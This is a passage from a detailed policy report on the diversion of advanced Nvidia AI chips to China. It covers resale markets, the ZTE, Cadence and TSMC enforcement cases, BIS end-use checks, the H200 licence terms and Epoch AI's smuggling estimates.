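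The match for V4-Pro points slightly towards renting rather than smuggling, because Tom's Hardware reported that smugglers preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to move than the large racks that commonly hold GB200 and GB300 chips. But the rack in Shanghai shows that such racks can reach China too. DeepSeek's access to Blackwell chips is therefore well supported, while the claim that the chips were smuggled still depends on The Information's unnamed sources.

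The same researchers found Blackwell traces in recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The newest models they could read from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu matched Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800s China bought lawfully.

### The resale market

Smaller buyers could find restricted chips without an elaborate scheme. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by Semafor in July 2024, found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were Nvidia chips. Buyers could usually get them within weeks, and some sellers offered servers with eight high-end chips for about $300,000. Earthmade, the California reseller, allegedly ordered servers from a U.S. manufacturer in January 2024 for about $280,000 each. If the machines were comparable, the markup was only about 7%, which suggests that many sellers were competing.

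A month later the New York Times reported on Chinese state-affiliated buyers. C4ADS, which supported the investigation, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips after October 2022, including some on the Entity List.

The market seems to have grown in 2025. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times estimated that China obtained about $1 billion in advanced AI processors in the three months after the United States tightened its controls. That tightening was presumably the April 2025 restriction on the H20. If so, the period includes the weeks in late April and May when the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted $510 million in servers. Either one intermediary supplied about half of the total or the estimate was too low.

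C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, an average of about $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server. This looks like small-lot trade alongside the much larger schemes in the U.S. indictments. The figures come largely from trade data, which depend on what shippers declared. BIS's November 2026 country rule covers Malaysia but not Vietnam or India.

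Reporters from the hardware review outlet GamersNexus met middlemen, users and repairers in China for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). Some repair shops salvaged parts from dead circuit boards of banned chips. Nvidia says it does not service diverted systems, but this deters buyers less if a local shop will repair the systems.

A 2026 purchase suggests that restricted chips were still available but scarce. Shenzhen University paid about $36,000 for each H100 that September, close to the $37,500 per chip implied by the 2024 server price. Computer hardware normally loses value quickly, so a price that hardly moves in two years is a sign that supply has not caught up with demand. But this is only one order, and the 2024 figure includes the rest of the server.

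Renting looks much cheaper than buying. If each of Northwestern Polytechnical's two January contracts covered one server for seven months, the university paid about 11 yuan ($1.50) an hour for each H200. At that rate, the price of one H200 it bought in October would have covered more than four and a half years of continuous rental.

### Profit, tolerance or direction

The people moving the chips mostly seem to have done it for money. The Wall Street Journal found a Chinese student who received $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs. The student was glad to "do something for my country" and also to "make a little extra money". In the Atlanta case, Kelly's draft message offered possible partners millions of dollars per order, with no mention of serving China.

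Many of the accused also worked in the chip and server trade. They include Super Micro's American co-founder, a U.S. distributor in the Tampa case, and employees of Nvidia and Super Micro in Taiwan. Sales staff and resellers generally benefit when an order goes through. The charges announced in the U.S. cases are for export, smuggling, fraud and money-laundering offences, not for acting as agents of the Chinese government.

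Chinese law explains much of why the trade could be so open inside China. Selling and buying the restricted chips was not illegal on the mainland, according to *Tech war*, a 2024 South China Morning Post article on Chinese tenders. A shop in Shenzhen did not commit an offence just by selling an H100, though a courier who failed to declare chips at the border might break Chinese customs law. Open advertising is therefore weak evidence that officials were protecting smugglers. China has no duty to enforce American export law, and its embassy in Washington told the New York Times that it opposed the "weaponization" of technological and economic issues.

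The state's own dealings with the chips are better evidence of tolerance. Buyers used official military procurement channels to publish many of the notices that WireScreen studied. Shanghai Kezhan, the company with the 32 H200 servers, borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, and the documents went to Chinese regulators. *The Trail of Nvidia's Blackwell Chips* (Shalev, 2026) traces both lenders in the Shanghai filings to the city's government, though this is one journalist's newsletter and needs confirmation. At least some state bodies knew that public institutions were buying American chips or lending against them. It is less clear whether they knew that a particular chip had been smuggled.

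A weaker example involves China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, reported finding 32 Nvidia B300 chips in China Telecom's network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell where the chips were. They may not have belonged to China Telecom, because a carrier's network also connects its customers' machines.

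State direction would mean that officials ordered, organised or deliberately financed the smuggling. The military tenders are the closest evidence of this. A unit that requested an A100 in 2024 wanted a chip the United States would almost certainly not license, and it may not have cared how the supplier got it. But a laboratory choosing familiar hardware could have written the same tender without instructions from Beijing. The U.S. allegation that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military does not establish state direction either, since a military customer can benefit from smuggling without organising it.

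Beijing, however, has tried to help Chinese chipmakers by discouraging companies from buying U.S. AI chips, Baptista reported. That would include legal chips such as the H20. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes a ban on U.S. chips, as well as energy subsidies of up to 50% for companies that bought domestic ones. China's internet regulator has also called some U.S. graphics products a security risk.

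Costello found that procurement records often listed servers containing American chips as "domestic" Chinese products. A centrally directed programme would be unlikely to need this disguise to satisfy China's own rules favouring domestic technology. The aim may instead have been to hide the chips from American investigators.

Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases does not rule out state direction of the smuggling, because a government could push ordinary companies towards Huawei while helping its weapons laboratories obtain Nvidia's best chips. Its policy has also shifted, and in March 2026 sources told Reuters that Beijing had approved purchases of the H200. But the public evidence for an organised state programme is thin. The procurement findings from C4ADS, Reuters and WireScreen establish that state bodies sought restricted chips and signed contracts for them, but do not identify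 an official who told anyone to smuggle them. The evidence supports the view that the intermediaries acted mainly for private profit and that at least some Chinese authorities tolerated the trade, but it does not show that the state directed it.

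## Promises made to the U.S. government: settlements, official visits and licence conditions

Lying to the U.S. government is riskier for a buyer than lying to a server maker, which may go unquestioned, because BIS can demand a company's records, fine it and stop American firms from supplying it. BIS also publishes orders that explain its findings, so broken promises to the government are usually better documented than broken promises to sellers. The fullest record concerns ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment. The case predates the chip controls, but it shows how a company behaved under terms much stricter than those in any end-user certificate.

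### ZTE's two settlements

In March 2017 ZTE settled with three U.S. agencies after admitting 380 violations of the EAR. It had used American equipment to build networks in Iran and had illegally shipped telecommunications equipment to North Korea. The combined penalty was $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million for seven years and also suspended a seven-year ban on receiving U.S. exports. In return, ZTE promised to commit no more violations, submit six audit reports and answer BIS's questions truthfully.

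The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had reason to doubt ZTE's assurances. Ninety-six of ZTE's 380 violations concerned efforts to mislead investigators, according to the BIS *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. In early 2016, ZTE had set up a team of employees to destroy or hide records of its recent business with Iran. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000). The team also hid the records from ZTE's outside lawyers, who unknowingly passed false statements to the government.

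ZTE then broke a minor promise. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, it told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. On 2 February 2018 BIS asked for each person's current job, pay and bonuses. ZTE did not send the letters of reprimand it had described until about a month after that request. All but one of the people concerned had received their 2016 bonuses. ZTE admitted the false statements in a call on 6 March.

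ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken such risks throughout the investigation. A severe penalty is therefore not enough reason to believe a promise. A company may have a lot to lose while the managers who have to keep its promise would rather not punish their colleagues.

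BIS activated the seven-year ban on 15 April 2018. ZTE lost its supply of American chips and software and had to halt major operations (Freifeld and Lynch, 2025, *China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US*). President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, expressed support for the company. BIS approved a second settlement on 8 June and, after ZTE had paid, lifted the ban on 13 July, 89 days after activating it.

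| BIS's terms | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | $661 million | $1.761 billion, including $361 million already paid |
| Paid under this settlement | $361 million | $1 billion |
| Held back in case of a breach | $300 million, suspended | $400 million, in escrow at a U.S. bank |
| Probation | Seven years | Ten years |
| Suspended export ban | Up to seven years | Ten years |

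The escrow account, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018), made the second settlement easier to enforce, because BIS would not have to collect the $400 million from Shenzhen-based ZTE if the company broke the terms again.

### What ZTE did under supervision

ZTE's criminal plea also put it under the supervision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, which appointed a monitor to audit its compliance. Judge Ed Kinkeade reviewed the results in March 2022 (*United States of America v. ZTE Corporation*, 2022). ZTE had started with almost no export compliance programme. By 2022 the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled had one, although the judge called the programmes' true effectiveness "questionable". ZTE's cooperation had improved after the 2018 ban, and the monitor had been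 able to audit its businesses worldwide.

Kinkeade credited the monitor with much of this progress. ZTE had dismissed all its senior executives in 2018, but only because the Commerce Department forced it to, and the outgoing executives chose their successors. Kinkeade also credited the monitor's team with catching the false claims about discipline, whereas according to BIS's order, ZTE admitted they were false after BIS requested information. In both accounts, ZTE told the truth only after questions from outside the company.

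The improvement did not last. In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiring to commit visa fraud. The scheme allegedly brought Chinese scientists to the United States ostensibly to do research at Georgia Tech but actually to work for ZTE. ZTE did not tell the court about the indictment, and its cooperation with the monitor declined at around the same time. The monitor also reported that ZTE had failed to correct improper exports of controlled goods, lacked compliance programmes at some affiliates, and relied on untested or flawed compliance software.

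After a hearing, Kinkeade found the visa fraud allegation against ZTE true, under a lower standard of proof than a criminal trial requires. He summed up ZTE's record of compliance as "sometimes", but let the probation end. ZTE had already served the maximum five years and paid the maximum fine, and it was unclear whether the law allowed him to punish it further. He thought a company in that position had little reason to cooperate.

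The ZTE case is good evidence that a supply ban and an outside monitor can change a company's behaviour when a large fine alone has not. ZTE still gave the government false information after paying $892 million, but after the ban it replaced its leaders and admitted auditors. The ban, the new managers and the longer supervision all came within a few months, so it is hard to know which mattered most. The decline in 2021 suggests that the effect depends on the company still having something to lose. The president's support for ZTE in 2018 may also have weakened the threat of a ban, since the next company could reasonably hope to negotiate its way out.

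The Commerce Department's own ten-year monitoring of ZTE continues until 2028. In December 2025 Freifeld and Lynch reported, citing unnamed sources, that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle a Justice Department investigation into foreign bribery, and that the Commerce Department was reviewing whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement. The most recent suspected bribery was in 2018. ZTE said it opposed all corruption. Apparently, neither department had announced an outcome by early December 2026.

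### Cadence and the university's other name

An American seller, as well as a buyer like ZTE, can be responsible for a false end user. Cadence Design Systems, a San Jose, California, company that sells chip-design software and hardware, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls. The plea was part of the $140 million resolution in which BIS relied on what the company had reason to know.

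From about September 2015 to September 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent products 56 times to a customer called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). BIS valued these exports at $45.3 million. CSCC was another name for China's National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 because it had used American components to build supercomputers, according to the Justice Department's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million*.

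Some of the subsidiary's employees in China knew who CSCC was. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025), BIS added further names, including CSCC, to the university's entry in 2019 and 2022. For at least the first few years, a compliance officer who screened the name "CSCC" would therefore have found no match. If BIS added the name in 2019, Cadence may have kept selling to CSCC after an ordinary search would have produced a match.

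Cadence also transferred design tools without a licence to Phytium, a chip company closely associated with the university. The Justice Department's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* dates the whole conspiracy from February 2015, the month of the Entity listing, to April 2021.

An end-user certificate from CSCC would have done little good, because the employees handling the account already knew that the name was a cover. It would have been better for someone outside the sales team to ask where the equipment was installed and who was using it. Design tools come with installation and technical support, so Cadence probably had records that could have shown both.

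BIS's share of the penalty was about $95 million, roughly twice the value of the exports to CSCC. By contrast, the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, half the value of the $72 million in controlled goods and software it sold to Huawei between 2020 and 2024 (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales*). A company that expects to pay half the value of its sales has much less reason to check a customer carefully than one that expects to pay double.

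### Huawei's chip design and TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. In 2020 the United States tightened its foreign direct product rule, which applies U.S. export law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The change was meant to stop foundries such as TSMC from making chips for Huawei. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020.

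In October 2024 it emerged that TechInsights, which takes chips apart to see how they were made, had found a TSMC-made die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and said it had contacted the Commerce Department on its own initiative.

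Huawei allegedly gave the design to Sophgo, which passed the blueprints to TSMC as if placing an ordinary order. TechSpot's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine over chip* attributes this account to unnamed people who spoke to Reuters. Nobody has published what Sophgo told TSMC about the chip's end user, so it is unclear whether Sophgo gave a false assurance or TSMC accepted Sophgo as the customer without asking further.

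Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered*. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule and had "never launched the 910B chip", the Taipei Times reported. The match is stronger evidence than either denial. TSMC had lawfully made the original Ascend 910 before the rule, so a TSMC die in a Huawei processor could have been old stock. That explanation is hard to sustain if the die matches one that Sophgo ordered. But the match does not show how Sophgo got the design.

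Huawei's denials now also deserve less weight because a jury has found that it lied to other companies about its business. On 24 November 2026, after a three-month trial, a federal jury in New York convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries of violating sanctions on Iran, lying to banks, laundering money and stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). The case did not concern the Ascend chips.

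Unlike a seller of finished servers, TSMC received the full design before making anything. It also had records of the original Ascend 910, which the Sophgo chip closely resembled. Comparing the two designs might have exposed the connection before production began. Foundries promise customers to keep their designs confidential, so TSMC would have needed a team that could compare designs without revealing one customer's work to another.

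Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* reports that TSMC apparently made enough silicon for Huawei to assemble around a million processors with two dies each. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that many of the main dies in the later Ascend 910C reportedly came from TSMC. Each measured about 665 square millimetres, which is very big for a chip. A large order for such dies from a Chinese designer was a reason to ask which product they would go into.

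The U.S. government responded by ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping certain advanced chips to China. It also moved to put Sophgo on the Entity List, according to The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip*. In April 2025, Reuters' *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip* cited two unnamed people who said TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. A $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in sales, because the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions. There was apparently no public record of a penalty by early December 2026.

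TSMC has since warned investors that it cannot guarantee where its chips end up. This warning is reasonable for chips that pass through several distributors, but less so for chips made from a design that a customer gives directly to TSMC. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives urged the government to enforce an existing rule on how chipmakers check their customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

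### Official visits in China

BIS could follow up an assurance from ZTE or Sophgo with an end-use check at the company in China, but China's Ministry of Commerce has to allow and arrange the visit.

Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce Department official, said the ministry routinely "constrained" these checks and sometimes gave BIS only half a day to finish one, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). This is one former official's recollection rather than a count of visits. Half a day is very little time to inspect a large data centre, and arranging the visit through a ministry also gives the company notice. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly used replicas and a hair dryer to prepare for an official visit.

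On 7 October 2022, the day it released the first chip controls, BIS set deadlines for this kind of cooperation. The policy relies on two lists. The Unverified List names foreign companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Sellers can still ship many goods to these companies, with extra paperwork and restrictions, but the Entity List is much stricter.

The policy has two steps:

1. BIS requests a check. If the host government's inaction prevents it for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
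2. If BIS still cannot carry out the check after another 60 days, it starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

BIS changed its rules on the same day to support the second step, clarifying that a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" could be grounds for adding a company to the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). It also added 31 companies to the Unverified List and removed nine, all of them in China. The additions included the memory chip maker YMTC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). For companies already on the list, the second 60 days began immediately, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. Their deadline was therefore 6 December 2022.

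The early results suggest the pressure worked. BIS later took 27 companies off the Unverified List after verifying that they were legitimate, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*. A Chinese company that needs American parts has good reason to press its government to allow a visit, and the deadline makes that more urgent. Some of those checks might have happened anyway, and the number of companies removed doesn't show how thorough the checks were.

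The policy can also be unfair to a company that is willing to admit inspectors, which may still lose its suppliers because a ministry does not answer BIS's request. For a seller, an Unverified listing may therefore indicate an uncooperative government as much as a dishonest customer. Removal from the list does not guarantee compliance either, because a company can still resell its chips after the inspectors' visit.

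BIS also cannot apply the policy to a buyer it does not know about, because it needs a company's name and address before it can ask to visit. Many of the Chinese customers in the smuggling cases never appeared in the export papers, so BIS would not have started the two-step process for them.

Checks are easier where the host government helps. In June 2025 BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore with local law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The departments did not disclose what the agents found. BIS did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 17 months later, so other sellers may learn nothing from even a completed visit for a long time.

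### The terms for selling H200 chips to China

An exporter that wants case-by-case review under BIS's January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China must make several certifications. President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" there. The policy covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed, including AMD's MI325X.

The table groups the main conditions by who has the information and how BIS could test it.

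| Condition | Who has the information | How BIS could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as described and stay within the limits | Exporter | An independent U.S. laboratory tests a sample from each shipment |
| Total exports of the product to China and Macau are at most half of U.S. shipments, measured by computing power | Exporter | Sales records in the United States |
| The exports do not delay American orders or divert factory capacity | Exporter | Order books and production contracts |
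| No military or weapons use, and no access for banned users | Mostly the purchaser | Intelligence, or a visit with Chinese consent |
| The purchaser screens its customers and secures the site | Purchaser | Written procedures, or a visit with Chinese consent |
| A list of remote users from China and seven other countries | Purchaser | Usage records, if the purchaser provides them |

The laboratory test is the strictest of these conditions. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It also chooses the sample itself, so an exporter cannot submit only chips that it knows will pass. The test can establish that a chip is no faster than the exporter said, but not whether the chip will later be diverted to another user.

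Restrictions on AI models are the hardest to verify. If the purchaser rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the purchaser will not pass model weights trained on the chips to any end user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Someone can copy the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, as a file in minutes without moving a server, so an inspector counting chips would not detect the transfer.

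BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate". It has not committed to visiting a set share of sites or to returning after delivery. It expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year, few enough for staff to examine each one closely if they have the time.

Purchasers also may not freely resell the chips. Reexports and transfers within China still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An approved company that sold some of its H200s to a military university would ordinarily be breaking U.S. law, even though the original import was legal.

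### What has shipped, and whether the terms are reliable

Few H200s had reached China by mid-2026. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the total for mainland China and Hong Kong was a "very small quantity".

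Shipments then increased. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). That is about a tenth of the maximum of 100,000 that U.S. licences are understood to allow each company. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each allowance has to stay outside the mainland.

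That restriction is hard to reconcile with the January policy, which kept the presumption of denial for shipments to Chinese companies' sites in third countries. BIS can approve a licence despite the presumption, and may have done so here. If the chips go to a country that readily admits American inspectors, they will be easier to check than chips in China, but the purchaser will still decide who uses them remotely.

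BIS's argument for the policy is mainly commercial and strategic. In a BIS press release, Kessler said that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Another argument is that licensing helps enforcement. A licensed sale gives BIS the purchaser's name and a list of remote users, which it doesn't get when a server is smuggled. ByteDance and Tencent would risk future deliveries by reselling their chips, and a legal supply may reduce demand for smuggled ones. The exporter also has a reason to be careful, because its own certifications expose it to liability, a risk the law firm ArentFox Schiff highlights in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

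Critics can cite The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, in which three unnamed people say Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales. The certifications about users and sites depend on someone at BIS questioning them, and an official under pressure to approve a sale has less time to do that. Faster approval does not prove that staff skipped any checks.

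The threat behind the terms is also weaker than the one ZTE faced. ZTE could not operate normally without American parts, and it had $400 million in escrow and a monitor auditing its businesses. The January policy requires neither a deposit from the purchaser nor a resident monitor. Chinese companies can increasingly buy domestic AI chips, as Beijing has encouraged them to do, and James describes those chips as cornering the Chinese market. Losing access to the H200 would hurt ByteDance or Tencent but probably would not force either to halt major operations.

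BIS could make the existing terms more reliable by checking a random sample of the 20,000 chips delivered by August. It would have to ask China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange visits to any chips in mainland China.

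## Estimating how many chips were diverted

Smugglers had probably already brought far more chips into China than the roughly 20,000 H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent under licence by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, measured here in 8-bit calculations per second. That total would be about a third of China's computing capacity. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

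Nobody has counted the diverted chips, so Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways, from cases of diversion seen outside China and from the resale market inside it. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so the two methods should give roughly the same answer.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 diversion cases from indictments and press investigations. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalent figure is higher mainly because a B200 counts as about two and a half H100s.

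Epoch AI then makes two adjustments. It assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, since some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and that only about 25% of smuggling has come to light. Applied directly to the list, those two figures give:

282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Epoch AI's own median for the diversion side is much lower, about 530,000, mainly because it first reduces the counts for the two largest cases. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro's servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips did. Taking the middle of each range lowers the list's total from 282,000 to about 191,000, and the same calculation then gives about 610,000. The remaining difference could come from similar reductions to the smaller cases, or from multiplying the medians of lopsided distributions, which does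 not give the exact median of the product.

The detection rate matters more than either discount:

| Share of smuggling detected | All allegations at face value | Super Micro and Megaspeed discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,260,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 380,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 280,000 | 190,000 |

The table includes both 60% and 80% because Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate. Its main text gives 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The central estimate is nearly the same either way, but using 60% instead of 80% as the upper limit raises the low end of the estimated number of diverted chips by about a third.

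Epoch AI bases its 25% detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders. At a 25% detection rate, the discounted calculation implies that about 460,000 H100-equivalents escaped notice. Smuggling that many would take three more schemes of the full size alleged in the Super Micro case, or about 260 the size of Hao Global's, which Epoch AI puts at 1,776 chips. Three more schemes as large as the first seem possible, given that investigators took until 2026 to charge anyone in the Super Micro case.

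Discovering a new case is mostly a reason to raise the detection rate, because the estimate already allowed for undetected schemes. In September 2026, for example, prosecutors charged Earthmade's owner over purchases made in 2023 and 2024. If its roughly one thousand servers held eight H100s each, adding those chips to the list and dividing by the 25% detection rate again would raise the total by more than 25,000. But the total should change only if the case is larger than expected.

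### How much depends on two cases

Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the diversion-side evidence, and Megaspeed for 111,000. Together they make up 89% of that total, but neither figure is a count of chips known to be in China.

The Super Micro figure is based on the $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1. At the same average price, the $510 million in servers that prosecutors have traced to China would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has good reason to estimate more, because the indictment says that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

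The Megaspeed figure is weaker because it depends on the assumption that every chip missing from Nvidia's count was diverted. Even among the smaller cases, two entries linked to the Singapore fraud case account for more than half the computing capacity. They are worth $390 million, the same amount Singapore prosecutors gave for the transactions in that case. Public accounts of the investigation trace those servers to Malaysia but not to China.

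### What the December indictment changes

Epoch AI treats Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate companies, and notes that Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. The superseding indictment of December 2026 complicates this by alleging that Super Micro's co-founder, Liaw, helped Megaspeed get more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. According to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), Super Micro says it blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025, which suggests that the two had done business before then.

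Even if Company-1 and Megaspeed are separate companies, some chips may appear in both figures. The roughly 8,000 chips in the alleged Japanese order would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents if all were B200s, and counting them twice would inflate the list's total by about 7%. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also among Company-1's purchases, the discounted estimate would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000, but there is no evidence in the public accounts of an overlap that large.

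The indictment could also raise the total. A sale to a Japanese company would not appear in Company-1's $2.5 billion, and if Megaspeed never imported the servers under its own name, they would not be part of the 50,000-chip gap either. The allegation also makes it more likely that some of the missing chips went to China. If Epoch AI now assumed for Megaspeed, as it does for Super Micro, that at least half the chips were diverted, the discounted estimate would rise to about 700,000.

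The detection rate is also uncertain. If the two largest known schemes involved some of the same people, there may be fewer large smuggling networks than the list suggests, and investigators may have found a larger share of them. But U.S. authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 without announcing it, so they may know of other large cases that are missing from any public list. Until prosecutors say how many servers went through Megaspeed, the indictment is a better reason to widen the range of estimates than to move its midpoint.

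Nvidia may be able to determine the overlap from its own records. The Straits Times reports that the company has delayed its quarterly filing while it examines possible export control violations.

### Estimating from the resale market

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, a range based on press reports of the market. For 2025, when fewer reports counted sellers, it widens the range to 20–200. It generally assumes that a seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

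On a logarithmic scale, the middle of those ranges for 2024 is about 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that only about 82% of chips go through sellers. Adjusting for this raises the hand calculation to about 144,000 chips for the year. A full simulation will tend to give more, because a few very large sellers can pull the average well above 1,600.

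Epoch AI allows for much larger sellers from April to July 2025, when the United States was restricting the H20. The Financial Times had reported that one of them, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. The resale method's median estimate for the two years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the methods with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity. Each time, it takes a weighted average of the diversion and resale results, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities.

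The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, even though that figure has less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. For example, if the diversion result is 500,000, a resale result of 2 million raises an equally weighted average by 750,000, while one of 200,000 lowers it by only 150,000. A weighted average of the two medians would have been below 615,000, so at least 45,000 of the headline figure comes from how Epoch AI combined the results.

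Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two methods rarely produce extreme values in the same draw. The narrower interval is justified only if their errors are independent. But both methods rely partly on the same press investigations, and five of the cases on the diversion list also appear in the resale evidence, so the published interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

### Earlier and later estimates

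The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first of the main public estimates in October 2023, when it guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled smuggling by shell companies, which bought small amounts from resellers, and by real cloud companies, which bought in bulk and sent on part of their purchases. Prosecutors' current allegations about Megaspeed closely resemble the second method.

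*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, took CNAS's figure for 2024 and added its own estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The same model had produced an estimate of 240,000 before the Super Micro charges, so that one case raised the 2025 estimate by 30%.

The table gives medians in H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets. Epoch AI converted CNAS's chips into H100-equivalents for this comparison.

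| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS's 140,000 chips | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | None | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | None | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100, while Epoch AI's conversion accounts for the older A100s among them. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more B200s and B300s than ChinaTalk does. The three ranges overlap widely, but this is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would provide, because ChinaTalk built on CNAS's result and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's resale model.

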